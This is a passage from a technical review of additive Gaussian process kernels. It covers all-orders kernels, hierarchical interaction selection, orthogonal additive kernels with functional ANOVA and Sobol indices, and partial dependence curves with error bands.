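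Because the kernel has so few parameters, it can't weight each interaction separately. In the Friedman function, $x_4$ has the largest effect but interacts with nothing. A large signal variance for $x_4$ also raises the prior variance of every pair that includes $x_4$. The fitted surfaces for those pairs can still be flat if the data support it, but the user has to inspect them to know whether they are.

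### Summing every interaction cheaply

A kernel with all orders has $2^D-1$ terms, which is over a million for 20 inputs, and the model needs its value for every pair of training points. Duvenaud and colleagues avoid listing the terms by using the Newton–Girard formulae, a classical result about sums of products. Let $e_n$ be the sum of all products of $n$ different $z$ values, so that the kernel is $\sigma_1^2e_1 + \dots + \sigma_D^2e_D$. Let $s_k = z_1^k + \dots + z_D^k$ be the sum of the $k$-th powers. Starting from $e_0 = 1$, each $e_n$ follows from the earlier ones:

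$$e_n = \frac1n\left(e_{n-1}s_1 - e_{n-2}s_2 + e_{n-3}s_3 - \dots \pm e_0s_n\right).$$

The case $n=2$ shows why this works. Multiplying $e_1$ by $s_1$ gives the square of the sum, which contains every pair twice and every $z_i^2$ once. Subtracting $s_2$ removes the squares, and halving leaves each pair once. For $n=3$, the product $e_2s_1$ contains each triple three times, along with unwanted terms such as $z_1^2z_2$. Subtracting $e_1s_2$ removes these terms but also subtracts every cube $z_i^3$, and adding $s_3$ cancels the cubes.

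Suppose that two points have the same value of the first input and differ increasingly in the others, so that the four kernel values are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The power sums are $s_1 = 2.5$, $s_2 = 1.93$, $s_3 = 1.645$ and $s_4 = 1.4737$. The recursion then gives

$$\begin{aligned}
e_1 &= 2.5,\\
e_2 &= \tfrac12(2.5\times2.5 - 1.93) = 2.16,\\
e_3 &= \tfrac13(2.16\times2.5 - 2.5\times1.93 + 1.645) = 0.74,\\
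e_4 &= \tfrac14(0.74\times2.5 - 2.16\times1.93 + 2.5\times1.645 - 1.4737) = 0.08.
\end{aligned}$$

The last value is $1\times0.8\times0.5\times0.2 = 0.08$. If all the variance were on one order, the prior correlation between the two points would be $e_n$ for that order divided by its number of terms.

| Order | Terms | $e_n$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.16 | 0.36 |
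| 3 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The correlation falls as the order rises, so the order variances determine how far the model extrapolates as well as which components it contains.

The number of operations for each pair of points grows as $D^2$ instead of $2^D$. The derivatives that an optimiser needs to fit the lengthscales are also quick to compute, because the derivative of $e_n$ with respect to $z_j$ is $e_{n-1}$ computed from the other inputs. In the example, the derivative of $e_2$ with respect to $z_1$ is $0.8+0.5+0.2 = 1.5$. However, the recursion subtracts numbers much larger than the result, so rounding errors can build up when there are many inputs. Adding the inputs one at a time, with $e_n$ increasing by $z_d\,e_{n-1}$ for each new input $d$, gives the same sums without subtraction.

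### What the learned variances let a user plot

Duvenaud and colleagues fitted the kernel to seven standard data sets, capping the order at ten, and reported each order's share of the variance. The table lists every order with a share above 2% and the number of components the kernel has at that order.

| Data set | Inputs | Share of variance by order | Components at those orders |
|---|---|---|---|
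| Concrete (strength) | 8 | 1st 70.6%, 2nd 13.3%, 3rd 13.8%, 4th 2.3% | 8, 28, 56, 70 |
| Heart (disease or not) | 13 | 1st 77.6%, 10th 22.0% | 13, 286 |
| Servo (response time) | 4 | 1st 58.7%, 2nd 27.4%, 4th 13.9% | 4, 6, 1 |
| Housing (price) | 13 | 3rd 80.6%, 10th 12.7% | 286, 286 |
| Liver (disorder or not) | 6 | 3rd 99.7% | 20 |
| Pima (diabetes or not) | 8 | 6th 96.4% | 28 |
| Pumadyn (robot-arm motion) | 8 | 8th 99.5% | 1 |

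The Concrete dataset is the most encouraging case. A user can draw a curve for each of the eight inputs and a surface for each of the 28 pairs. Together, these curves and surfaces account for 84% of the variance. The rest comes from functions of three or four inputs, which a user can plot only by fixing some of the inputs.

For the heart data, 13 curves account for 78% of the variance. The other 22% comes from functions of ten inputs at a time, which no plot can show usefully. The curves show effects on an underlying score, which a fixed transformation turns into a probability of disease. A doctor could read the curves as general tendencies, but the ten-input functions might determine the prediction for an individual patient.

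For pumadyn, the fitted model has essentially one component, which depends on all eight inputs, so it is effectively an ordinary GP. The fit does at least show that one-input curves would be misleading.

However, a high-order term may reflect interactions among only a few inputs. An input with a very long lengthscale has almost no effect on any product that contains it. If only two of the eight lengthscales were short, the eighth-order term would behave like a single pair interaction, and one surface plot would show nearly all of it. The lengthscales are therefore worth checking before concluding that a model is unreadable.

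There are other reasons to interpret the shares cautiously. They describe the prior, and a component's share of the fitted function can differ. The data may not determine them uniquely, because an interaction term can absorb a one-input effect. The optimiser can also stop at a poor solution. Duvenaud and colleagues suggest this as one reason the full kernel sometimes predicted slightly worse than one of its special cases.

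The results support including intermediate orders, since the liver and housing data have third-order structure that no term in Plate's kernel matches. The results also fit poorly with the claim by Duvenaud and colleagues that the first few orders are typically enough, because the sixth order dominates for pima and the eighth for pumadyn.

### Choosing individual interactions

Weighting each order of interaction as a whole still leaves a user with many plots. Thirteen inputs give 78 pairwise surfaces, most of which may be nearly flat. Other methods therefore choose particular interactions.

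Smoothing-spline ANOVA, an older method from statistics, builds the components from splines and gives each one its own weight, so it can favour the pair $x_1,x_2$ over all others. The order variances cannot do this. But the number of weights grows quickly, so users usually stop at pairs, according to Duvenaud and colleagues. Even then, a model with 50 inputs needs 1,275 weights.

Bach (2009), in *High-Dimensional Non-Linear Variable Selection through Hierarchical Kernel Learning*, allows interactions of every order but searches them selectively. An interaction can enter only if all its sub-interactions are in the model. For instance, a component for inputs 1, 2 and 3 requires all three pairs and all three main effects. The method enforces this rule with a penalty on the components $f_J$, where $J$ is a subset of the inputs:

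$$\Omega(f) = \sum_J d_J\Big(\sum_{L\supseteq J}\|f_L\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The norm $\|f_L\|$ measures the size and roughness of a component, and the weight $d_J$ grows with the order of the interaction. Each bracket groups a subset with all the larger subsets that contain it. The square root allows the penalty to set a whole group to exactly zero. With four inputs, removing the group for $\{1,2\}$ also removes $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{1,2,4\}$ and $\{1,2,3,4\}$. The algorithm can therefore skip whole branches of the search, and Bach ran it with up to $4^{256}$ candidate terms.

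The hierarchy rule makes selection less precise. If the true function contained only a three-input interaction, the method would return all seven subsets of those inputs, and the user would have to work out that six were unnecessary. Bach's kernel also gives every term of order $n$ a preset weight $\alpha^n$. Without selection, such a kernel could not reproduce the heart profile, which has variance at the first and tenth orders and almost none in between. Duvenaud and colleagues add that users must set the hyperparameters by cross-validation and that the method has no noise model. It therefore doesn't supply error bars, which are a main reason for using a GP.

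In *Efficient and Interpretable Additive Gaussian Process Regression*, Ishida and Bergsma (2023) keep the hierarchy rule but return to GPs. They object that the all-orders kernel doesn't guarantee a hierarchy. The fit to the liver data shows this problem, since it put almost everything on three-input interactions and nothing on main effects. Their approach has the user propose several hierarchical sets of terms and compare the marginal likelihoods. The kernel for an interaction is the product of the kernels for its inputs, so adding an interaction introduces no new parameters. This simplifies the comparison but ties the prior strength of an interaction to that of its main effects.

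Ishida and Bergsma applied this to hourly nitrogen dioxide levels at 59 monitoring stations in London between January and May 2020, a period that includes the first COVID-19 lockdown. The inputs were location, day and hour of the day. Adding the interactions of location with day and with hour to the main-effects model raised the log marginal likelihood by about 26,000. Adding the day–hour interaction raised it by a further 72,000, and the three-way interaction by another 6,000. Across these models, the estimated noise fell from 14.9 to 6.5 micrograms per cubic metre, so much of the noise estimated by the main-effects model was actually structure.

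The plots remain readable despite the three-way term. The main effect of the hour has a morning peak and a smaller evening one, and adding the location–hour interaction gives a separate daily curve for each station. The day–hour term is harder to interpret. It could reflect a change in the daily cycle during lockdown, but it can also absorb weather that affected the whole city for part of a day, because the model had no weather inputs.

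Ishida and Bergsma also fitted the three-way interaction on its own, and it did far worse than the main effects. This is weak evidence against ordinary product kernels, because the model used one-input kernels centred so that each component averages to zero, and it had no constant term. It therefore couldn't represent even the average concentration of about 29.

Another approach is to choose small groups of inputs before fitting. *Fast Evaluation of Additive Kernels* (Wagner, Nestler and Stoll, 2024) uses one squared-exponential kernel for each group of, for example, two or three inputs, and reviews methods for forming the groups. This limits the number of plots, but the model cannot recover an interaction between inputs that never share a group.

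### What each approach costs to compute

In the table, $n$ is the number of observations, $R$ is the highest order, and $m$ is the number of grid values per input, written $m_j$ for input $j$ when it differs between inputs. The formulas show how computing requirements grow, leaving out constant factors.

| Approach | Choice of terms | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud and colleagues | all terms up to order $R$ | $n^2DR$ to fill the kernel matrix, then $n^3$ to factorise it |
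| Smoothing-spline ANOVA | usually main effects and pairs | $n^3$ for each trial set of weights without shortcuts, with $D(D+1)/2$ weights to set |
| Bach | a penalty selects a hierarchical set | polynomial in the number of selected terms, repeated for cross-validation |
| Ishida and Bergsma | the user compares hierarchical sets | $\sum_j m_j^3 + n\sum_j m_j$, on a complete grid only |
| Wagner and colleagues | small groups, formed before fitting | one fast approximate matrix product per group at each step |

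For the all-orders kernel, computing the interactions is rarely the slowest step. With 1,000 observations, ten inputs and ten orders, filling the kernel matrix takes about $10^8$ operations and factorising it about $10^9$. With 50 inputs and all 50 orders, filling the matrix takes more operations than factorising it, and a lower cap on the order would help.

Fitting the model to a large data set requires some structure that the computation can exploit. The London data form a complete grid of 59 stations, 147 days and 24 hours, or 208,152 values, after Ishida and Bergsma filled in the 0.62% that were missing. Factorising the full kernel matrix directly would take around $10^{16}$ operations. Because the grid is complete, they can decompose one small matrix for each input and combine the results exactly, which takes around 50 million operations. Earlier versions of this shortcut worked only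 for a single product term or for the full set of interactions, but centring the kernels extends it to any hierarchical set of interactions.

Complete grids are impossible with many inputs, because seven values for each of 500 inputs would make $7^{500}$ points. Højlund, Lykke-Møller and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist*, use an incomplete grid. The grid contains a reference point and every point that differs from it in at most $R$ inputs. The kernel has one variance per order, like the all-orders kernel, and its terms obey the hierarchy rule. Because the grid and the kernel share a structure, multiplying the kernel matrix by a vector takes about $mRn$ operations. The algorithm fits the GP by repeating these multiplications. With 500 inputs, interactions up to pairs and 4.5 million training points, fitting and prediction took 15 hours on 36 processor cores.

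The method suits simulations in which the user chooses where to run the model. Højlund and colleagues applied it to the energy of ten molecules as a function of 24 coordinates, with interactions up to order three. They computed only mean predictions because computing error bars for very large test sets is still slow. The grid design also hides some errors. If no training point differs from the reference in more than two inputs, a second-order model can fit any data on the grid perfectly, so a three-input interaction cannot be detected from those data. Checking for one requires extra runs away from the grid.

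At this scale, the additive form helps more with computation than with explanation. The molecular models have 2,324 components each, and the model with 500 inputs has 500 curves and 124,750 surfaces. To interpret such a model, a user would have to rank the components and discard nearly all of them.

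## The case for forcing each effect into its own component

The all-orders kernel put 99.5% of its variance for pumadyn on an eight-input component and 96% for pima on six-input components. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman argue in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) that such results made additive GPs look more complex than the data required. They suspect two causes. First, the components of an ordinary additive GP are not unique, so an interaction can carry effects that belong to a single input. Second, Duvenaud and colleagues measured complexity by the order variances, which describe the prior and not the fitted function.

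Lu and colleagues propose the orthogonal additive kernel (OAK), in which every component must average to zero over each of its inputs. An effect of a single input can then appear only in that input's own component.

### How effects move between components

Centring each curve, as in a GAM, stops a constant from moving between them. Interactions create a harder problem, because an interaction component can absorb a whole curve. For any function $h$,

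$$f_1(x_1) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = \big[f_1(x_1) - h(x_1)\big] + \big[f_{12}(x_1,x_2) + h(x_1)\big].$$

Both sides make the same predictions, but the plots for $x_1$ differ. Subtracting a single number from the interaction surface does not remove $h$.

Ordinary product kernels make this kind of mixing almost inevitable. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal inputs, and the interaction's kernel is a product of squared-exponential kernels with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1. Averaging a random draw over $x_2$ leaves a function of $x_1$ alone, whose prior variance is $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ of the original. Splitting many such draws into a constant, two main effects and a remainder gives these average shares of the mean square:

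| Part of the "interaction" draw | Share of mean square |
|---|---|
| Constant | 33% |
| Function of $x_1$ alone | 24% |
| Function of $x_2$ alone | 24% |
| Genuine interaction | 18% |

With eight inputs of this kind, the interaction among all eight makes up only 0.1% of an eighth-order product on average. A large eighth-order variance is therefore poor evidence that eight inputs interact.

Lu and colleagues showed the practical effect with the function $x_1^2 - 2x_2 + \cos(3x_1)\sin(5x_2)$, in which the last term is the interaction. They drew both inputs uniformly between $-1$ and 1, added noise with variance 0.01, and fitted the all-orders kernel from nine random starts. The optimiser ended at three different sets of hyperparameters. At one of them, averaging the interaction surface over one input at a time showed that it contained much of the parabola in $x_1$ and the straight line in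 $x_2$. The one-input curves also absorbed part of the interaction. The error bands on the curves were wide because the same effect could be assigned to more than one component.

With the constrained kernel, all nine runs reached the same hyperparameters. The curves had the right shapes and narrower bands. The curve for $x_1$ correctly lay below the true parabola by a constant, because the parabola's average belongs to a separate constant term. In this one small example, a user of the unconstrained model could have reached different conclusions about $x_1$ by changing the random seed.

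### Conditioning each curve to average to zero

The constrained kernel comes from the same rule that turns a GP prior into a posterior. Let $p$ be the probability density of an input, and let $f$ be a random curve with kernel $k$. The curve's average over the input distribution is

$$S = \int f(s)\,p(s)\,ds.$$

An integral is a limit of weighted sums, so $S$ is jointly normal with the values of the curve. Its mean is zero, and its covariances follow from the kernel:

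$$\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),S] = \int k(x,s)\,p(s)\,ds, \qquad \mathbb{V}[S] = \iint k(s,t)\,p(s)\,p(t)\,ds\,dt.$$

One can now treat "the average is zero" as a noise-free observation and condition on $S=0$. The result is a GP with mean zero and kernel

$$\tilde k(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{\int k(x,s)\,p(s)\,ds\;\int k(x',s)\,p(s)\,ds}{\iint k(s,t)\,p(s)\,p(t)\,ds\,dt}.$$

The average of $\tilde k(x,x')$ over $x'$ is zero. Averaging makes the second integral in the numerator equal to the denominator, so the fraction reduces to $\int k(x,s)\,p(s)\,ds$ and cancels the average of the first term. The average of a curve drawn from the new prior therefore has variance zero, so every such curve averages to zero.

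Durrande, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2011), in *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis*, derived the same kernel geometrically. They split the space of functions a kernel generates into the functions with average zero and a remainder of at most one dimension. Lu and colleagues credit the idea to Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant's related work on additive kernels.

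For a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and a standard normal input, the formula becomes

$$\tilde k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2} - 0.866\,e^{-(x^2+x'^2)/4}.$$

The prior variance falls from 1 to 0.13 at $x=0$ but only to 0.88 at $x=2$. The covariance between the values at these two points changes from 0.14 to $-0.18$. Both changes occur because most inputs lie near zero, so a curve that is high there has to be low elsewhere to average to zero.

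Lu and colleagues also give versions for other input distributions, including mixtures of normals. For a categorical input, the integrals become weighted sums over the categories. For irregular data, a user can sum over the observed values. Any numerical approximation must still produce a valid kernel. Durrande and colleagues point out that a sum over a fixed grid produces a valid kernel, since it gives exactly the kernel for functions that average to zero on the grid. Drawing fresh random samples for each evaluation does not guarantee a valid kernel, and the resulting function may not even be symmetric in $x$ and $x'$.

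In most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues applied an invertible transformation to each continuous input to make its distribution roughly normal. They fitted this transformation to the inputs alone, before fitting the GP. It changes which functions are smooth under the kernel, but not which functions are main effects or interactions. Without it, accuracy was similar but the models tended to need more terms, especially for the housing data. The transformation did not work well enough for the concrete data, so they used the observed values instead. How simple an OAK model looks therefore depends partly on how the user transforms the inputs.

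### Why products of these kernels give the functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA splits a function into a constant, main effects and interactions. With three inputs, it has eight parts:

$$f = f_0 + \big(f_1+f_2+f_3\big) + \big(f_{12}+f_{13}+f_{23}\big) + f_{123}.$$

The subscripts show which inputs a part depends on, so $f_{12}$ is a function of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each part except the constant must average to zero over each of its inputs. When the inputs are independent, this constraint determines every part. The constant is the overall average of $f$. The main effect of $x_1$ is the average of $f$ over all the other inputs, minus the constant. The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the average of $f$ over the remaining inputs, minus the constant and the two main effects.

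For interactions, OAK multiplies the constrained kernels of the inputs involved. Take $\tilde k_{12} = \tilde k_1\tilde k_2$, hold $x_2$ fixed, and average the random surface $f_{12}$ over $x_1$. This average has mean zero and variance

$$\iint \tilde k_1(s,t)\,\tilde k_2(x_2,x_2)\,p_1(s)\,p_1(t)\,ds\,dt = \tilde k_2(x_2,x_2)\iint \tilde k_1(s,t)\,p_1(s)\,p_1(t)\,ds\,dt = 0.$$

The surface therefore averages to zero over $x_1$ at every value of $x_2$, and the same argument applies if we swap the inputs or add more.

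Because the inputs are independent, we can average the function over them one at a time. Averaging over every input except $x_1$ removes every component that involves another input, leaving $f_0 + f_1(x_1)$. The model's $f_1$ is therefore the functional ANOVA main effect, and no function $h$ can move between it and an interaction. The argument fails when the inputs are correlated, and Lu and colleagues list their assumption of independence as a limitation.

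Each component of the posterior mean also averages to zero, because it is a weighted sum of constrained kernel functions that average to zero. Durrande and colleagues checked this on a standard two-input test function with 20 observations. With the constrained kernels, the averages of the fitted main effects and interaction were below $10^{-14}$ in size. With ordinary kernels, they typically lay between $-0.1$ and 0.3.

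The components are unique only for a given input distribution. For example, if $f = x_1x_2$ and the inputs are independent and uniform from 0 to 1, then $x_1$ has the main effect $0.5(x_1-0.5)$, because $x_2$ averages 0.5. If both inputs range from $-1$ to 1 instead, neither has a main effect. A main effect averages over the input distribution that the user specified, so two users with different operating ranges can correctly obtain different curves from the same function.

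OAK uses the constrained kernels in the all-orders sum, adds a constant term, and keeps one variance per order and the fast recursion. In an ordinary product, an input with a long lengthscale contributes a factor close to 1, so an eighth-order term can behave like a pair interaction. The constraint brings that factor close to zero. With lengthscale 10 and a standard normal input, its average variance is only 0.01, and a product with six such factors practically vanishes. The model therefore has to use its second-order term to represent a pair interaction.

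The separate order variances also matter. Durrande and colleagues used the product $\prod_i(1+\tilde k_i)$, which contains every order but does not let the user weaken a whole order. When Lu and colleagues tried this kernel on the concrete data, the first order accounted for 71% of the variance, the second for 16% and the third for 13%, compared with 97.1%, 2.6% and 0.3% for OAK. The two kernels had similar accuracy across their data sets, but the simpler product was harder to optimise and less numerically stable.

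Any fitted function has a functional ANOVA decomposition, so a user could fit an unconstrained model and compute the components afterwards. But for a general function, each interaction requires an integral and the components for all smaller subsets of its inputs, which Durrande and colleagues consider impractical at high orders. OAK provides the components directly, with error bands. Its prior also weights each interaction order separately, so fitting by marginal likelihood can favour a low-order explanation. Error bars for predictions must still include the covariances between components.

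### Measuring each component's share

Once the components are orthogonal, their variances over the input distribution add up to the variance of the whole function. The Sobol index of a set of inputs $u$ is the share that belongs to its component:

$$S_u = \frac{\mathbb{V}_{\mathbf{x}}[f_u(\mathbf{x}_u)]}{\mathbb{V}_{\mathbf{x}}[f(\mathbf{x})]}.$$

The subscript $\mathbf{x}$ indicates that the variance comes from varying the inputs, with the function held fixed.

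Durrande and colleagues use the example $f = x_1 + x_2^2 + x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs. The overall average is 1, because $x_2^2$ averages 1 and the other two terms average zero. Averaging over $x_2$ gives $x_1+1$, and subtracting the overall average leaves $x_1$ as the main effect of $x_1$. Averaging over $x_1$ gives $x_2^2$, so the main effect of $x_2$ is $x_2^2-1$. The remaining term, $x_1x_2$, is the interaction.

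| Component | Formula | Variance | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 1 | 1/4 |
| Main effect of $x_2$ | $x_2^2-1$ | 2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1/4 |

A linear regression on independent inputs from this distribution would find no effect of $x_2$, because neither $x_2^2$ nor $x_1x_2$ has a linear trend in $x_2$. But according to the Sobol indices, terms involving $x_2$ account for three quarters of the variance.

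For a GP with constrained kernels, the indices of the posterior mean have a closed form. Write $\alpha_a$ for the weight of training point $a$, as in the ordinary GP prediction, and $x_{ai}$ for that point's value of input $i$. The component for $u$ has posterior mean

$$m_u(\mathbf{x}_u) = \sigma_{|u|}^2\sum_a \alpha_a\prod_{i\in u}\tilde k_i(x_i,x_{ai}),$$

where $|u|$ is the number of inputs in $u$. This function averages to zero, so its variance is the average of its square:

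$$\mathbb{V}_{\mathbf{x}}[m_u] = \sigma_{|u|}^4\sum_{a,b}\alpha_a\alpha_b\prod_{i\in u}\Gamma_i[a,b], \qquad \Gamma_i[a,b] = \int \tilde k_i(s,x_{ai})\,\tilde k_i(s,x_{bi})\,p_i(s)\,ds.$$

When the inputs are independent, the integral over several inputs splits into a product of one-input integrals. A user only has to compute one matrix $\Gamma_i$ for each input, and then gets any interaction's index by multiplying matrices entry by entry. Lu and colleagues rank the components by these indices and, by default, drop components whose index is below 1%.

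The reported index uses only the posterior mean, so it leaves out posterior uncertainty. For a component drawn from the posterior, the expected variance over the inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{V}_{\mathbf{x}}[f_u]\big] = \mathbb{V}_{\mathbf{x}}[m_u] + \int \mathbb{V}[f_u(\mathbf{x}_u)]\,p(\mathbf{x}_u)\,d\mathbf{x}_u,$$

and the index ignores the last term. Suppose that a main effect has a posterior mean with variance 1 and an average posterior variance of 0.1, while for an interaction the values are 0.01 and 0.2. The reported index of the interaction is 1%, but its share of the total expected variance is 16%. A small index can therefore mean either that an interaction is weak or that the data were too few to reveal it. Before dropping a component, the user should check its error band.

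Durrande and colleagues tested how well the indices recover known values. Their test function has five inputs, with a sharp kink in each, and three of the inputs account for 99.99% of the variance. They averaged the results over 50 data sets of 50 points each. The table gives the indices for those three inputs.

| | Main effects | Pair interactions |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 43%, 24%, 19% | 6%, 4%, 3% |
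| Matérn kernel | 44%, 24%, 19% | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| Squared-exponential kernel | 33%, 19%, 14% | 1%, 2%, 3% |

The Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, recovered the main effects well but missed most of the interactions. The squared-exponential kernel, which OAK normally uses, also underestimated the main effects because it cannot easily represent kinks. It attributed about a quarter of the variance to components that have almost no effect in the true function. The indices describe the fitted model exactly, but they can describe the underlying process badly when the kernel is unsuitable.

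Noise had less effect in another test, with 20 observations of $x_1 + x_2^2 + x_1x_2$. When the noise variance was four times the function's variance under standard normal inputs, the estimated shares of variance for the three terms averaged 28%, 40% and 32%, compared with true values of 25%, 50% and 25%. This result is less impressive than the noise level suggests, because the observations covered the much wider range from $-5$ to 5, where the function's variance is about 133 and the noise variance was only 16.

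### How few components the fitted models needed

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiments of Duvenaud and colleagues with OAK, then applied it to two larger problems. They ranked the components, added them to the model one at a time, and measured the test error.

| Data set | Inputs | Highest order allowed | Possible components | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumadyn (robot-arm motion) | 8 | 8 | 255 | 3 |
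| SUSY (particle collisions) | 8 | 2 | 36 | 10 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 10 | 2 | 55 | about 5 |

The pumadyn result is the strongest evidence for separating the effects. Two main effects and the interaction between the same two inputs account for over 99% of the variance. These three components give the same test error as the full model, so the eight-input component that the earlier kernel found was unnecessary. A user can inspect the model with two curves and one contour plot. OAK allowed interactions among all eight inputs, so this simplicity was not built into the model.

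The comparisons for pima, heart and liver are less clear because Lu and colleagues capped the order at four to save computing time. OAK therefore could not have reproduced the sixth-order terms for pima or the tenth-order terms for heart. Those terms were probably not needed for accuracy, since OAK predicted about as well as the earlier kernel, but the experiment does not show whether OAK would have used them without the cap. Lu and colleagues also compared the complexity of the two kernels by their order variances. A functional ANOVA of the earlier models would show more directly how much of their high-order structure was genuine and how much was mislabelled main effects.

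The SUSY data contain five million collision events, and the task is to tell whether a process produces supersymmetric particles, which some theories of physics predict. Five main effects and five pair interactions account for 96% of the model's variance, with accuracy close to that of the best neural network in the comparison. The two most important inputs, missing energy and the momentum of one of the two measured leptons, account for about 70%. Higher values of both make a supersymmetric process more likely, while higher momentum of the other lepton makes it less likely. As with the heart data, these shares refer to an underlying score, not the probability itself. Because each component has at most two inputs, the 96% is a share of a second-order model and doesn't measure how much third-order structure the data contain.

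For the bank customers, four main effects and one interaction were enough. Age matters most, and the chance of leaving rises with age until about 55. Customers in Germany are more likely to leave than those in France or Spain, women more likely than men, and inactive members more likely than active ones. Lu and colleagues interpret the interaction between age and activity to mean that older customers are more likely to leave if inactive and more likely to stay if active.

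An orthogonal interaction shows only how the effect of age for active and inactive members differs from the average effect of age. The component for active members can fall with age even while their overall chance of leaving rises, if the main effect of age rises by more. To compare older and younger active members, a user has to add the main effect of age to the interaction. A plot of this sum, with one line for active members and one for inactive members, would be easier to read than the interaction alone.

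Fewer inputs per component can also make large data sets easier to handle. Sparse GPs approximate the full model with $M$ inducing variables that summarise the data, and their computing time grows as $nM^2$. For normally distributed inputs and a squared-exponential product kernel, the required $M$ grows as $(\log n)^D$. For OAK with interactions up to order $R$, Lu and colleagues derive a growth rate of $\binom{D}{R}(\log n)^R$. On pumadyn, OAK reached a given test error with fewer inducing variables than either the unconstrained additive kernel or the ordinary squared-exponential kernel.

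### Later extensions and software

Many simulations produce a curve instead of a single number, such as the deformation at each position along an aircraft fuselage. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes*, extend the method to this case. Their model for an output at position $t$ is

$$f(\mathbf{x},t) = f_0(t) + \sum_i f_i(x_i,t) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j,t) + \dots$$

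The constant becomes a mean curve $f_0(t)$, with an ordinary kernel and no constraint. At every position $t$, each other component must average to zero over each of its inputs separately. The output often varies much more with position than with the design, so treating $t$ as one more input would be simpler but could let $t$ account for most of the variance and hide the effects of the inputs an engineer can change.

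Tan and colleagues define a local Sobol index at each position and a global index that averages the component variances over all positions before dividing. The two can differ greatly. Suppose $f(\mathbf{x},t) = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_2$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and the inputs are independent with variance 1. Both inputs have a global index of 50%, but $x_1$ accounts for 99% of the variance at $t=0.9$ and 1% at $t=0.1$. An engineer who wants to correct the shape at one end would need the local index. The calculations use the distribution of the training inputs, so the user does not have to specify one. The model uses the same kernel over $t$ for every component, which is restrictive if one input causes gradual changes along the output and another causes sharp local ones.

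Users can now fit an orthogonal additive model with the `OrthogonalAdditiveGP` class in BoTorch, a Python library for Bayesian optimisation. The model contains a constant, a main effect for each input and, optionally, all pair interactions. With the `infer_all_components` option, it returns a separate posterior for each component, with a mean and a variance. For ten inputs, this gives 11 posteriors without interactions or 56 with them.

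BoTorch's *Releases* lists the orthogonal additive kernel among the highlights of version 0.9.0, from August 2023. The developers added the model class later, sometime between 30 November 2025, when it was still absent from the source files, and August 2026, when it was in the documentation. Before then, a user could fit a GP with the kernel but had to write the code that extracts the components.

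The class also has a function that evaluates all the main-effect curves in one pass. It sets every input to the same value and moves that value from 0 to 1. This works because each main effect depends only on its own input.

BoTorch's *orthogonal additive kernel* computes the averages by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum at a few fixed points, so it works with any one-input kernel. The inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and the quadrature gives equal weight to all parts of that range, so the components average to zero over the whole search range rather than over the trials so far. This suits Bayesian optimisation, which concentrates its trials near promising settings. If the averages were taken over the trials, the definition of a main effect would change as the search went on.

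## The case for an unrestricted kernel explained afterwards

An additive kernel makes plots readable by limiting what the model can learn, or at least by favouring simpler functions. If the limit is wrong, the plots are still readable but the model they show is wrong. In the earlier example with four corners, a first-order GP missed the true value by 5 while its standard deviation was zero. A post-hoc explanation avoids this risk because the user can choose whichever kernel predicts best and then explain the fitted model without changing its predictions.

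Product kernels suit this approach. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, point out that if each one-input kernel can approximate any continuous function of its own input, their product can approximate any continuous function of all the inputs. No first-order kernel can do this. The user can also choose the type of explanation after fitting, and many of the explanation tools work equally well on a random forest or a neural network, so a team can use the same tools to compare different surrogates.

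Palar and colleagues warn that most of these tools come from ordinary machine learning and often work poorly for simulations, where inputs can be highly correlated and engineers need rigorous uncertainty estimates. A GP helps with the uncertainty estimates because any average or weighted sum of its values is also normally distributed.

### Averaging a GP into curves

The simplest post-hoc explanation is a partial dependence curve, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw the curve for $x_1$, the user fixes $x_1$, averages the model's predictions over many settings of the other inputs, and repeats this for each value of $x_1$. With $N$ settings $\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_N$ of the other inputs, the curve is

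$$g_1(x_1) = \frac1N\sum_{b=1}^N f(x_1,\mathbf{z}_b).$$

For a GP, this average has a normal posterior. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, give its mean and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_1(x_1)] = \frac1N\sum_b \bar f(x_1,\mathbf{z}_b), \qquad \mathbb{V}[g_1(x_1)] = \frac1{N^2}\sum_{a,b}\mathrm{Cov}\big[f(x_1,\mathbf{z}_a),\,f(x_1,\mathbf{z}_b)\big].$$

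If the inputs are independent and the average covers their whole distribution, the curve equals the functional ANOVA main effect plus a constant. A user therefore doesn't need an additive kernel to plot main effects with error bands.

Averaging can also remove some of the spurious effects of a product kernel. In the earlier example with outputs of $+1$ at $(0,0)$ and $-1$ at $(0,3)$, the kernel gave $x_1$ equal and opposite effects at $x_2=0$ and $x_2=3$. The curve for $x_1$ is flat when averaged over these two values. Its standard deviation is zero at $x_1=0$, where the observations lie, and 0.57 at $x_1=1$, so the plot correctly shows that the data contain little information about $x_1$.

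The exact variance depends on the kernel's covariances, which may be wrong. Moosbauer and colleagues therefore suggest a simpler band that averages the $N$ variances and ignores the covariances. In the example, this raises the standard deviation at $x_1=1$ from 0.57 to 0.80. The simpler band is never narrower than the exact one, and in their experiments it was less sensitive to a badly chosen kernel.

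A flat curve doesn't prove that an input has no effect. Suppose that $f = x_1x_2$ and that the inputs are independent with mean zero. Averaging over $x_2$ gives

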